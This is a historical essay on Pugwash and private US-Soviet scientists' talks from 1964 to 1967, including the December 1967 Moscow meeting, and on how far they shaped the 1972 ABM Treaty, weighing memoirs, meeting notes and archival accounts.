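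This does not refute Rotblat, because Pugwash did not publish its working groups' discussions of disarmament, and much of the useful talk took place outside those groups. The April newsletter called informal conversation probably the most valuable feature of a Pugwash conference. It said that housing the Venice participants in three hotels, one across the water from the others, had unfortunately left fewer chances to meet privately in the evenings. Vietnam also took up a great deal of time, perhaps at the expense of other subjects, and Rotblat's talks must have competed with it for attention.

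| | Gell-Mann, speaking in 1997 | Rotblat, speaking in 1994 | Pugwash newsletters, 1964–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the paper | Kaysen, Ruina and Gell-Mann | Ruina, he thought | Do not name the authors |
| When the Indian conference met | A few months before the summer of 1964 | 1965, he thought | 27 January to 1 February 1964 |
| Millionshchikov's first response | "Completely crazy" | He listened and defended the Soviet view | Do not report it |
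| When he came round | By the summer of 1964 | Some time after the Venice talks | Do not report it |

The disagreement about authorship may be slight, since Rotblat could have remembered only the person who presented the paper. He dated the Indian conference a year too late, but he was right that Venice came the year after it. Gell-Mann's dates for 1964 are more accurate, and the title of the proceedings published by Pugwash (1964) confirms the date of the Udaipur conference. But Gell-Mann made a more serious mistake in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, which puts the Glassboro summit in 1965, two years too early. This makes it look as if the idea went from a cafeteria table to a summit within a year.

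The two accounts of Millionshchikov's change of mind are compatible if he was interested by the summer of 1964 but convinced only later. Rotblat's "a little later" could mean 1966. The next Pugwash conference, planned for Addis Ababa around the start of 1966, was mainly about developing countries, and the next one on disarmament was due in Sopot, Poland, that September.

Rotblat's story allows a less flattering reading, in which Millionshchikov put the generals' objections to the Americans and asked for more detail because his superiors had told him to find out how they reasoned. Rotblat inferred what had happened in Moscow from how Millionshchikov behaved in Venice, and named no Soviet source. He was also describing the achievements of an organisation he had helped to found, to an interviewer who had told him she wanted to show how such dialogues affected Soviet military policy. Ruth Adams,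 an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* who had been at Pugwash from the beginning, was more cautious in Spencer (1995), *Interview with Ruth Adams*. When Spencer asked about encounters that had influenced policy, Adams said this was the wrong way to put the question. She thought the most important thing Pugwash had done was keep alive a sense of international community.

### Minders, translators and independent scientists

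Gell-Mann thought most of the Soviet scientists at Udaipur were "pretty much afraid to open their mouths". Millionshchikov could speak because of his rank and his good standing with the Communist Party. The Americans could not tell whether the silent delegates agreed with him.

V. P. Pavlichenko attended both the June 1964 meeting and the Venice conference. The newsletters list him as an ordinary participant, but Gell-Mann and Rotblat said he worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service. According to Rotblat, Pavlichenko came to the first Pugwash conference in 1957 as the translator for the head of the Soviet delegation, Alexander Topchiev, and altered what Topchiev said. Eugene Rabinowitch, founder of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had grown up in St Petersburg and would point out where the translation differed. Rotblat also noticed passages in Soviet papers that did not fit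 the rest of the text, and openly challenged them.

In *A meeting in Moscow*, Gell-Mann tells a story about Pavlichenko that he must have heard from others. Kaysen and Doty were sharing a hotel room in Moscow and complained to each other that their Russian-born colleague George Kistiakowsky had a much better one. When they reached the front desk, Pavlichenko said he had heard that they did not like their room. The story may have been embellished in retelling, but it suggests that the American visitors thought someone was listening to them.

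Soviet scientists came under the most pressure when a discussion produced a document. In 1973 Vasily Emelyanov, who had been on the Soviet team in June 1964 and at Venice, led a working group and signed its statement. Rotblat recalled that a KGB man arrived late and more or less forced Emelyanov to withdraw his name, and he thought Emelyanov never got over the humiliation. Rotblat said the Soviets worried less about what people said than about a paper that openly contradicted their policy. This happened years after the missile-defence talks, but if the same caution already applied then, it would help explain why neither the Udaipur nor the Venice statement mentions missile defence.

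A few Soviet scientists were too eminent to be easily intimidated. Rotblat's chief example was Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, who was already on Pugwash's Continuing Committee by the previous conference (Pugwash, 1963). Artsimovich argued with other Soviet delegates in front of foreigners and did not care what the minders thought. Rotblat said much the same of the physicist Igor Tamm and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. He believed that Moscow allowed this because it wanted a channel for real debate and knew that Western scientists would not respect a delegation of party officials. However, some people stopped coming, and the others presumed that they had gone beyond what Moscow would tolerate.

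Artsimovich may have mattered as much as Millionshchikov in the argument about missile defence. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, credits both men with helping to persuade their government to accept limits on ABM systems. But the witnesses to the talks of 1964 and 1965 say far more about Millionshchikov, perhaps because a loyal official who changed his mind made a better story than an outspoken, independent scientist.

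Some of the trust between the scientists predated the Cold War. Adams remembered the physicist Peter Kapitza standing up at the 1960 conference in Moscow, with tears running down his face, to greet colleagues he had not seen since before the Second World War. The Americans also had critics at home. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee's *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (October 1964) examined Soviet attempts to influence the conferences. An American who came back from one with new sympathy for a Soviet argument would have had to explain why.

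Meeting in private eased the pressure but did not remove it. Millionshchikov gave the official answer somewhat theatrically at Udaipur, where his delegation was around him, but when he found Gell-Mann alone at Dubna, he made his point in one sentence.

### An old fear and a new one

The fear that Millionshchikov expressed at Udaipur already existed. The Americans learned at breakfast how hard it would be for a Soviet official to argue against missile defence.

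Some Soviet officials also already doubted that missile defence would work. Khrushchev had been openly sceptical in 1960, before his later boasts. Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, recalls that Kirill Novikov, a senior colleague at the Soviet Foreign Ministry, was among the first there to take a serious interest in limiting ABM systems. Novikov headed the ministry's division for international organisations from 1964 and, according to Timerbaev, understood that the design problem was nearly impossible to solve. Novikov could have reached that view without help from American scientists.

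A Soviet official could doubt that interceptors would work and still think building them was harmless. The American paper argued that even a poor defence was dangerous. Talensky was not persuaded, but Millionshchikov seems to have accepted the argument. If Rotblat was right about the question the generals sent Millionshchikov back with, they had begun to consider what the Americans would build in response to a shield, as well as whether it could protect Moscow.

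## The private Moscow meeting of December 1967

From 28 to 30 December 1967, the study group met at the House of Scientists in Moscow, under the auspices of Pugwash and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Historians can follow the meeting almost hour by hour because an American took notes. The confidential record, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, has 44 pages of discussion. Burr (2021), in *What an Insane Road We Are Both Following*, published papers on the meeting for the first time.

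Besides Paul Doty, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger, the American group included Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, and Jack Ruina, who co-wrote the Udaipur paper. George Rathjens directed systems evaluation at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. Benjamin Brown of Harvard was the group's secretary and may have taken the notes.

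Mikhail Millionshchikov led the Soviet side. Lev Artsimovich, Peter Kapitza and Vasily Emelyanov already knew Western scientists from Pugwash. Aleksandr Shchukin came from the commission that coordinated weapons production. The others included Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer; Aleksandr Vinogradov, a geochemist; Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry; and Georgi Arbatov, director of the Academy's institute for the study of the United States.

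More Soviet officials sat at the back and said nothing. The National Security Archive identifies one as Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov, who handled arms control for the General Staff, and another as a KGB colonel. It identifies a third as Sergei Sokolov, the first deputy defence minister, but the American record seems to give only his surname, which is common.

### Permission to meet

Millionshchikov had been trying to arrange the meeting for about a year. In November 1967 the US National Security Council (1967) circulated an unevaluated intelligence report on his difficulties. Late in 1966 he had thought he could invite an American group, but he failed to get clearance and blamed the growing war in Vietnam. He then hoped to hold the meeting in September 1967, after a Pugwash conference in Sweden. V. P. Pavlichenko, whom Rotblat and Gell-Mann took for a KGB man, told the Americans that approval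 had come "from the top", but it came too late for them to travel. In October Millionshchikov offered the December dates.

He wanted no publicity, because he expected China to use any news of the meeting as propaganda against Moscow. Pugwash would pay for it, apparently so that the Soviet Academy could keep its distance from the meeting.

That October Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara for advice. His group had heard that Kosygin had cleared the idea. It had also heard that official talks probably could not start before the 1968 American presidential election, but that scientists could begin private technical talks at once. Doty admitted that he could not be sure how well his channel was connected to decision-makers in Moscow. His only evidence of Kosygin's approval seems to have been the word of his Soviet contacts, who wanted the Americans to come.

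The White House staff's covering note called the invitation a sign of interest, but warned that it could be a "fishing expedition" before official talks. An informal CIA comment was more encouraging. Soviet scientists had mostly favoured talks throughout 1967, and had complained that their biggest problem was opposition from the military, whom Kosygin always seemed to listen to. The CIA guessed that the scientists had won permission in September. It noted that Moscow had responded cautiously to McNamara's announcement of an American ABM system that month, leaning slightly towards negotiation. If the guess was right, the announcement had not hurt the scientists' case, and may even have helped it.

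### A briefing and two agendas

The Americans also sought information about Soviet weapons. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, officials at their Washington briefing on 5 December were curious about the Tallinn defences, new ICBMs on mobile launchers, and a missile that put its warhead briefly into orbit on the way to the target. The officials thought this missile looked like a first-strike weapon, perhaps for use against American airfields.

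They also suggested answers. If the Soviets raised the American plan to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, the visitors could call it a response to uncertainty about the Moscow and Tallinn systems. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, preferred the visitors to have no formal link with the American embassy, even if that meant finding their own interpreter. He also advised them to stop using the word "freeze", which had taken on bad connotations. When they offered to carry American seismic data to Moscow, he said the first delivery should go through official channels.

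Two days later Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov an agenda. He wrote that it seemed almost too late to prevent a new round of the arms race, but that they had to try. Initials in the margin of a copy appear to show which American would speak on each subject.

On the first morning Millionshchikov said that the Soviets accepted this agenda, and then read out a rather different one.

| Subject | American agenda | Soviet agenda |
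|---|---|---|
| Causes of the arms race | New technology, overreaction and misread intentions | A general analysis of the strategic situation |
| Offensive weapons | Limits on the number or kind of missiles and bombers | A freeze, then cuts to a "minimum umbrella" |
| Missile defence | Whether the two sides could agree on limits | Ways to reduce ABM systems and keep them thin |
| Checking compliance | How far each side could rely on its own means | Not listed |
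| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then under negotiation | Its role in strategic security | How to overcome the remaining obstacles |
| Vietnam and general relations | Not listed | Ways to end the war and improve relations |

The "minimum umbrella" was the Soviet name for a minimum deterrent. The surprising item on the Soviet agenda was a proposal to reduce anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which Soviet speakers had been defending since 1964.

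### 28 December: what was driving the arms race?

Doty told the Soviets that his group's views were close to the administration's, but that its members would speak as individuals and say when they differed from the administration. Explaining the American fear, he said that both sides' retaliatory forces had seemed safe in the early 1960s because attackers could overcome any imaginable defence. The Soviet build-up, multiple warheads, China's nuclear progress, better ABM technology and changes in the exchange ratio now threatened that confidence. He expected each side to overreact until it suspected the other of planning a first strike.

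Doty did not ask for a ban on missile defence. He said that both countries seemed determined to have thin systems, and that these would not upset the balance if they stayed thin, but nobody could be sure they would.

Ruina described the American plan in the official terms, as a thin defence against China. He added that Soviet policy and statements had strongly influenced the decision to build it, because American opponents of missile defence found it hard to argue their case while the Soviet Union was building its own system. He called multiple warheads essentially a way of getting through defences, as the officials in Washington had suggested. But he conceded that they could also do more damage than single warheads, and that the other side might take them for a first-strike force.

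Wiesner departed further from American policy by favouring a minimum deterrent. He said he had once imagined 100 to 200 missiles on each side, and he thought an ABM system would be extremely unsettling at that level. But he thought it might be useful if both countries had abolished their offensive weapons, as protection against a few that someone had built in secret.

Shchukin asked whether the Americans were claiming that ABM systems had caused the move to multiple warheads, and said that if so, he disagreed. Rathjens said they were, and that the American response was perhaps an overreaction. He then asked whether the Soviet mobile ICBM was a response to the American ABM plan. The record contains no reply.

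Shchukin had some reason for doubt. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff, who wrote in May 1966 that the Moscow system would only slightly disturb American war plans. Keeny thought a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it.

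Shchukin also feared that interceptors might serve as offensive weapons, in which case a country that gave up its missiles but kept its defences would still be dangerous. Wiesner agreed that someone might conceivably convert them. The American fear was different, that a shield would back up a first strike.

Kapitza asked why the Americans objected to Soviet missiles on mobile launchers when they had for years praised their own Polaris submarine missiles because an attacker could not destroy them. Rathjens answered that submarines were large and that an adversary could count them during construction. Wiesner said that if a factory turned out mobile missiles like sausages, nobody outside would know how many there were. This was a reasonable answer about verification, but it did not address Kapitza's argument about surviving an attack.

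Khvostov was pleased that the Americans were now willing to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he called very different from what they had said at Udaipur. Millionshchikov agreed that there had been a definite advance. American officials had also tried to deal with missile defence separately. In January 1964 William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, suggested over lunch to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries renounce major ABM systems. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes Dobrynin's recollection of the lunch.

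Doty asked what was driving the Soviet build-up, since American forces had levelled off. He pressed hardest on what would be possible once the war in Vietnam was over, and said the answer would be the most useful message his group could take home. The day's talk ended with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emelyanov feared that West Germany would escape international controls.

### 29 December: Vietnam

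The second session did not start until five in the afternoon because the presidium of the Soviet Academy was meeting. The session dealt only with Vietnam, a subject that takes up about a third of the record. Millionshchikov said he had not met a scientist in any country who thought the war morally or politically justified. Vinogradov apologised for his emotion and said Vietnam made his flesh creep.

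Kissinger explained the American government's position and then looked for a way around it. He said the United States did not want to spend its resources on keeping a Communist government out of South Vietnam under all circumstances, but would not withdraw in a way that looked like a military defeat. He and Wiesner both wanted the Soviet Union to help bring Hanoi to negotiations. Several Soviet speakers replied that Washington should first stop the bombing.

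The next morning, Kapitza asked to return to the subject of Vietnam. He compared the American army with Napoleon's in 1812, which took Moscow but could not govern it. Arbatov asked Kissinger what form a bombing halt might take. Kissinger suggested that a trusted intermediary could state its own understanding that negotiations would follow, while the United States privately told the intermediary that the halt was unconditional, so that both sides could save face. Millionshchikov said that no intermediary could succeed unless Washington showed the will to end the war.

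Vietnam was a real grievance, but it also gave the Soviets a reason not to commit themselves on missiles. Millionshchikov had said on the first day that he could not imagine an arms agreement while one side's actions might lead to a military confrontation. Yet the two governments were already negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Doty later pointed out.

### 30 December: how thin is thin?

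Blagonravov opened the discussion of missile defence by saying that everybody would welcome a perfect screen against missiles. But no real defence was perfect, he said, so its effect on offensive weapons needed study. He thought engineers would keep improving the range, accuracy, power and reliability of missiles whatever the other side did about defence, but he conceded that defences could affect the number of missiles.

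Shchukin agreed with him on both points. Both men accepted much of the American argument about the arms race, though they still denied that Soviet defences were to blame for multiple warheads. They conceded more than Kosygin had in London in February.

Neither man gave up the principle of defence. Shchukin repeated at length the Soviet view that improving one's defences was "perfectly moral" at every level of armament. He also wanted to know whether the American system would stay as limited as Washington said.

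Wiesner had written a memorandum for the meeting, which the Soviets had in Russian translation. In it he acknowledged that Americans had previously proposed a ban on missile defences, that the Soviets preferred to limit offence and defence together, and that the Soviet approach was the practical one. He listed four possibilities: let the arms race run; ban defences and freeze offensive weapons; ban defences and cut offensive weapons; or limit both. Khvostov chose the last. He added, as what he called a private opinion, that inspection should come only at a later stage. This differed little from the known Soviet position, since Wiesner had noted in the memorandum that the Soviet Union had disliked plans that required inspection.

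Doty then tried to get a specific answer. The United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers and had described its light ABM system in detail. He asked whether, if it stayed at that level apart from maintenance and improvements in quality, there was a point at which the Soviet Union would also stop, and whether his hosts could imagine a date. Millionshchikov preferred to consider the question from "a more general viewpoint" and talked about confidence between governments.

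His answer did include a rare account of his own reaction in 1964, when Ruina argued for a ban on defensive systems. The Soviet side had opposed the idea and not thought it necessary to analyse it. He said a ban on defence alone was something "we could not put to our own public let alone to ourselves", because memories of the Second World War were too vivid. He was satisfied that the Americans had since changed their position.

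This does not fit easily with Gell-Mann's story of the message at Dubna. Millionshchikov was speaking less than four years after Udaipur, whereas Gell-Mann and Rotblat told their stories about thirty years after it. But he had Soviet officials behind him and good reason not to appear to have changed his mind. He may have come to accept that an ABM race was dangerous but still thought a ban on defence alone was impossible.

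Millionshchikov also explained why he would not take the American questions to his government yet. If he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he would be "examined as if he were a student", and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. This explanation makes Rotblat's belief that Millionshchikov collected arguments for use in Moscow look more plausible.

The Americans kept asking what the Soviets feared. Ruina invited them to name the American weapons that worried them, and said he would be just as troubled by an American first-strike capability as by a Soviet one. Rathjens made what the note-taker called an earnest plea for information. He asked whether the Tallinn system was meant for bombers, missiles or both, whether the Soviet build-up would stop at equality or was aimed at a first strike, and what the orbital missiles were for. He warned that without answers, Washington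 would assume the worst.

He got none, and Kapitza complained instead that American bases with missiles surrounded the Soviet Union. When several Americans told him their foreign bases had no missiles, he replied that the aircraft there could carry nuclear weapons. Blagonravov's strongest words were about an American ally: "The German desire for nuclear weapons terrifies us." None of the Soviet speakers described an American shield as part of a first strike, though Shchukin came closest when he worried about the dual use of interceptors.

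Wiesner again spoke openly about his disagreement with his own government. He and Ruina had advised it against missile defence, and he had written an article in *Look* magazine criticising the decision to deploy. Just before lunch he asked whether Millionshchikov really wanted to discuss how to keep ABM systems thin. Millionshchikov said he did, but added that "our information is also too thin". Artsimovich said that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick systems, and that perhaps the people who had introduced the distinction should have given it some thought.

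After lunch Doty proposed that both countries keep the same number of interceptors and radars, small enough not to upset the balance. Shchukin objected sharply that a system thin enough to have no effect on the balance between offence and defence would be a "cobweb" and stop nothing, while a system aimed at third countries was bound to be ambiguous. His objection challenged the central American claim that the planned system would be strong enough to stop China but too weak to worry Moscow. Some Soviets had already told Americans privately that they thought the system might really be aimed at the Soviet Union.

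Nobody resolved this. The two sides drew up a list of questions for later study, which Doty and Millionshchikov then revised. Among other things, it asked:

- whether they could find acceptable limits on ABM systems, and how these should relate to limits on offensive missiles;
- whether both countries could confine themselves to retaliatory forces;
- whether defences for missile sites should count separately from defences for cities;
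- how much they could agree on without inspection inside each other's territory;
- how far they could improve weapons whose numbers were limited.

In his first draft, Doty had asked how the two countries could limit ABM systems. In the revised list, the question was whether they could find limits that both would accept, which committed the Soviets to less. Shchukin added a question about the preconditions for talks and mentioned Vietnam. Doty asked whether arms talks would really have to wait until the war ended. After a long pause, Millionshchikov said he was going through the list in his mind to see what else to add.

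The last session was about trade and scientific exchange, but missile defence came up too. Artsimovich appealed passionately for American computers to use in scientific work. Wiesner sympathised, but said advanced computers were essential to an ABM system and exporting them would help the Soviet Union build one.

### The limits of the notes

The notes mostly paraphrase the speakers, so they give one American's version of what people said. He heard the American side in his own language and wrote down its arguments step by step. He reduced Shchukin's long argument for missile defence to one sentence, although this was the Soviet position his colleagues most needed to understand.

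He also seems not to have known who Shchukin was. The notes misspell Shchukin's name throughout, and a correction describes him only as an academician from an electrotechnical institute in Leningrad. An American reading the notes would not have known that the most persistent Soviet questioner was a lieutenant general from the weapons bureaucracy. Officials in Washington would surely have given his doubts about the American system more weight if they had known.

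The notes show that nobody explained the Tallinn system, but not why. Secrecy may have prevented the Soviet scientists from answering, or they may not have known the answer. Rathjens suggested that Soviet silence could be hiding plans for a first strike, but he was inferring this from a lack of information. Burr writes that the Americans shared their thinking about new strategic weapons; the Soviets shared much less of theirs.

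### What reached the two governments

The Americans had hoped for a commitment to official talks but left Moscow without one. Doty said it would be a great advantage to start talks while McNamara was still Secretary of Defense, but Millionshchikov called the meeting purely academic and said the questions were not ready for governments. He also would not name a date for the next private meeting.

Doty promised to deliver the Soviet views on Vietnam to Washington, and he had told McNamara that his group always kept the government informed, so officials probably heard about the meeting. But the record ends with the farewells on 30 December, and neither it nor Doty's letter shows what he and Kissinger reported afterwards or whether anyone acted on it.

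Washington had already proposed talks, so a report on the meeting would not have had to change American policy on them. Its most useful news would have been that the Soviets were willing to discuss keeping ABM systems thin if the deal also covered offensive weapons. Moscow agreed to official talks in the summer of 1968, sooner than Doty's contacts had predicted. The timing is consistent with some influence from the meeting, but no document from the meeting links it to Moscow's decision.

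If the meeting affected policy, it more likely did so in Moscow. Millionshchikov was reluctant to take the American questions to his leaders before he could answer them, but Gryzlov, who worked on arms control for the General Staff, could tell his superiors what he had heard from the back of the room.

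## How far the talks shaped the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, a little over eight years after Mikhail Millionshchikov had called the American case against missile defence crazy. Crediting the scientists' talks with the treaty involves four claims, each supported by less evidence than the one before: that Americans persuaded Soviet scientists, that those scientists reached the Soviet leadership, that the leaders accepted the argument, and that accepting it changed what they did.

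### The case for influence

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case for the talks' influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). Using Russian archives and interviews with Russian and Western participants, he concludes that scientists and activists working across borders at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy by supplying a closed society with information and ideas. On missile defence he argues partly by elimination. He thinks that neither the Soviet leaders' desire for an arms agreement nor any other motive was decisive, because they were still too optimistic about the technology. In his view, only the stability argument could persuade them to give up something they thought might work, and the scientists who had met Americans were well placed to explain it to them.

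Kubbig claims a greater influence for Pugwash and the study group, which he calls an "epistemic community", a network of specialists whose recognised expertise gives them authority on policy. He credits them with changing Moscow's position on ABM systems and with getting the Soviet Union to adopt the American scientists' whole approach to arms control, which had been alien to it.

The answer depends heavily on what these writers could find in Moscow. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista recalls working in the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He singles out as particularly valuable a report on fifteen years of Pugwash that Millionshchikov drafted in September 1972. Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the treaty to justify continued government support, so he had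 a strong reason to present Soviet participation as a success. Notes of a March 1994 conversation, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994), record that Evangelista had by then worked in the Soviet archives and that they held less than one might hope.

### Would the scientists have changed their minds anyway?

The best-supported of the four claims is that some Soviet scientists moved towards the American view. Murray Gell-Mann and Joseph Rotblat both remembered Millionshchikov changing his mind, though they disagreed about when, and in December 1967 he was still refusing to consider a ban on defence alone. Evangelista and colleagues write that the Soviet participants in Pugwash did not at first accept the logic of deterrence on which the American view rests, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

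Soviet specialists might have picked up the case against missile defence without the meetings, since American strategists were publishing their doubts about it and the specialists followed the American debate. But those articles were about what was good for the United States, and a Soviet reader could fairly ask why an American would want Moscow to stay undefended. Someone who kept meeting the same Americans could see that some of them, such as Jerome Wiesner and Jack Ruina, opposed the American system too, which was better evidence of good faith than any argument about exchange ratios.

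However, a few Soviet critics who never attended Pugwash reached similar conclusions by reading American work and thinking about the technology. They were unusually independent, so they are a poor guide to what a loyal official like Millionshchikov would have done. Kirill Novikov of the Foreign Ministry is harder to explain for those who credit the scientists. According to Timerbaev, who worked under him, Novikov thought that trying to build a defence would provoke the other side into adding offensive weapons, which is the arms-race half of the American argument. Timerbaev does not explain where Novikov got the idea, and he was writing some forty years later, when it had become common.

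### Who could reach the leadership

The Soviet scientists held senior posts. The National Security Archive's list of those at the December 1967 meeting describes Millionshchikov as vice-president of the Academy, chairman of the Soviet Pugwash Committee and a former deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, a leading centre of nuclear research. Artsimovich ran the Academy's department of general physics and astronomy and sat on its presidium. These posts gave scientists like them ways to reach the Communist Party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the premier Alexei Kosygin and the officials who handled arms control.

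They also worked under people the leaders respected. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, must have talked about arms control with colleagues who attended Pugwash, and at an important meeting on offensive forces he argued for concentrating on deterrence. This may be the closest the surviving evidence comes to showing such ideas at the top of the Soviet state. But the meeting was not about interceptors, and Keldysh could have reached his view without help from anyone who had attended Pugwash.

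Officials who attended the talks could also report the arguments to their superiors. The observers at the December 1967 meeting included Anatoly Gryzlov of the General Staff, Deputy Chairman V. M. Karetnikov of the Military-Industrial Commission, and Mikhail Shelepin of the Foreign Ministry. The main bureaucracies with an interest in missile defence were therefore represented. At a Pugwash conference the same year, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits on ABM systems and a military official in the same delegation spoke against them, and their disagreement attracted the attention of political leaders. Evangelista also thinks that a KGB man in the Soviet delegation could have reported directly to the top leadership.

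All of this shows that scientists had the opportunity to influence Soviet leaders, but very little direct evidence shows that any of them argued for limits to Brezhnev or Kosygin in person. Soviet secrecy could account for this, and people rarely record informal conversations with ministers. Still, much of the argument for influence rests on who could have spoken to whom, and the opponents of limits had access too. Aleksandr Shchukin, as deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, was probably closer to decisions about interceptors than Artsimovich was.

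### A file in the Foreign Ministry

Timerbaev gives the only step-by-step account of how the American argument moved through the Soviet government. From early 1964, American representatives began to raise the idea of renouncing ABM systems with Soviet ambassadors and ministers, and with well-known Soviet scholars who attended Pugwash. News of these approaches reached the Foreign Ministry, and Novikov told Timerbaev to collect it all.

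By late 1965 or early 1966 the file was thick. Novikov, who was leaving on holiday, told his subordinate Timerbaev to raise the matter with the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at a good moment. Novikov wanted the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, to order a thorough study and work out a Soviet foreign policy position on ABM systems. Gromyko grasped the point at once and asked for a note to the Central Committee, which Timerbaev brought him almost the next day. Gromyko signed it on the spot, and his only change was to cross out the three-month deadline in the draft decree.

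In the row that followed, Shchukin rang Timerbaev on the government telephone line and invited him to the Kremlin. Over several visits he lectured Timerbaev, with some sarcasm, on how anyone could forbid defence. Timerbaev regarded him as one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet system, but Shchukin did not win outright. On 18 March 1966 Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, received instructions to take the first soundings on limiting ABM systems, provided that the deal also covered offensive weapons. He put this to William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, who was unenthusiastic about the package.

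This is the recollection of one participant, who also had a favourite teacher to honour. But it is specific about dates and people, and it does not flatter him much. If it is right, Pugwash scientists did help put missile defence on the Soviet government's agenda, though only as one of several sources in a file that mixed official and unofficial approaches. The Foreign Ministry may not have seen much difference between the two kinds of approach. Two of the three Americans who wrote the Udaipur paper had recently held government posts, and Evangelista and colleagues note that American participants sometimes kept in close touch with the White House to make themselves more credible to foreign colleagues.

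When the Soviet scientists proposed at the December 1967 meeting that ABM systems be kept thin as part of a wider deal, Soviet diplomats had already had permission to explore such a package for twenty-one months. Millionshchikov and his colleagues may therefore have been presenting a position their government already held. If the scientists influenced Moscow's decision to explore a deal, they did so in 1964 and 1965.

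### What American officials told Moscow

At lunch on 16 January 1964, eleven days before the Udaipur conference opened, Foster suggested to Dobrynin that both countries renounce major ABM systems. In the passage of Dobrynin's memoirs that Nazarkin quotes, Foster said such a system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Timerbaev thought that Robert McNamara also took part in the conversation, but Dobrynin's account mentions only Foster. The Soviet ambassador therefore heard an American proposal to give up missile defence before Millionshchikov heard one over breakfast in India.

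Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation in later talks on strategic weapons, believes that American reasoning reached Soviet leaders "in the long run". His account is about diplomats and does not mention the scientists.

Kosygin had certainly heard the argument by February 1967, when British prime minister Harold Wilson and foreign secretary George Brown raised it with him in London. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes from the British record, which a British diplomat let him read but not keep. The senior official who sent the notes to the White House called them the best insight yet into how Soviet leaders saw the issue.

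Brown asked for an understanding to halt ABM systems before things went too far. Kosygin replied that the Soviet Union had taken no final decision. He found it very odd that President Johnson and McNamara seemed to be asking why anyone should build defences when offensive weapons were cheaper, and he called this obscurantism and misanthropy. Any child knew that offensive weapons were easier to buy, he said, but he asked what sort of philosophy concerned itself with killing people as cheaply as possible. When Brown answered that he was worried about an arms race, not about saving money, Kosygin said that he "fully understood" the view that one side's defences stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons, but he did not think this settled the matter. He argued that nuclear war would become impossible if every country could perfect its defences, and that if the two sides scrapped them,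 the money would go into missiles.

Near the end, however, Kosygin said that he did not want to develop ABM systems and that they were very costly. He added that the position was complex, and that the Americans and British had raised the question without taking many circumstances into account. So he knew the arms-race argument well enough to repeat it, and disliked the expense, but he still objected on principle.

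Kosygin had not moved far by June, when he met Johnson at Glassboro State College in New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* collects what each side said there about missiles. It was probably written after the National Security Council discussed, in February 1968, what Kosygin had actually agreed to. On the morning of 23 June, Johnson asked for talks on ABM systems and complained that three months had passed since the Soviet side had said it was willing to hold them. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were a much greater source of tension. At lunch, McNamara urged limits on both kinds of weapon. Kosygin asked what mankind would gain from a ban on ABM systems alone, and said he would agree if McNamara would consider the whole arms race together. McNamara repeated that he was proposing that. In the afternoon, Kosygin was still shocked by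 a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

Two days later Kosygin again objected that the Americans seemed to want to talk only about defence, and Johnson again denied it. Kosygin offered to bring a delegation of experts to the United States if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but he saw little chance of success while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

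The Americans also made concessions at Glassboro. In 1964 Foster had wanted both countries to renounce missile defences, and in 1966 he had been unenthusiastic about a package covering both defences and offensive missiles. By the summer of 1967 the president and his defence secretary were both insisting that they had always meant to discuss the two together. American officials and scientists persuaded the Soviet side to negotiate about missile defence, and the Soviet side persuaded them to include offensive missiles.

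The records of the London and Glassboro conversations do not mention crises or first strikes, though Brown and McNamara may have raised the subject without anyone writing it down. A Soviet leader who knew the American case only from what was recorded would have learned that missile defence feeds the arms race, but not that it might tempt its owner to attack, although the Udaipur paper had covered both dangers.

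### Other reasons to give up missile defence

Soviet leaders had several reasons to limit ABM systems that did not depend on anyone persuading them. One was that their system was not working well. Construction around Moscow slowed in 1968, the year the Soviet government agreed to talks, and even the finished system could have done little against the American missile force. If Soviet leaders had concluded that no useful defence was in sight, they would have lost almost nothing by agreeing to limits, whatever they thought about the effect on stability.

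Evangelista's case depends on Soviet leaders not having already given up on missile defence. Some evidence supports him, including General Batov's 1967 remark about the high command's support for a system and the continued Soviet research of the 1970s. Timerbaev, in a passage that Nazarkin quotes, says that the Soviet Union was making progress with the technology when the official talks began, but in his own memoir he calls attempts to build an ABM system futile. Both statements can be true, since engineers can make progress towards something that will never stop a large attack, but they show how hard it is to say what "Moscow" believed. The evidence does not settle whether the leaders were still hopeful in 1970, and much of the dispute about the scientists' influence depends on that question.

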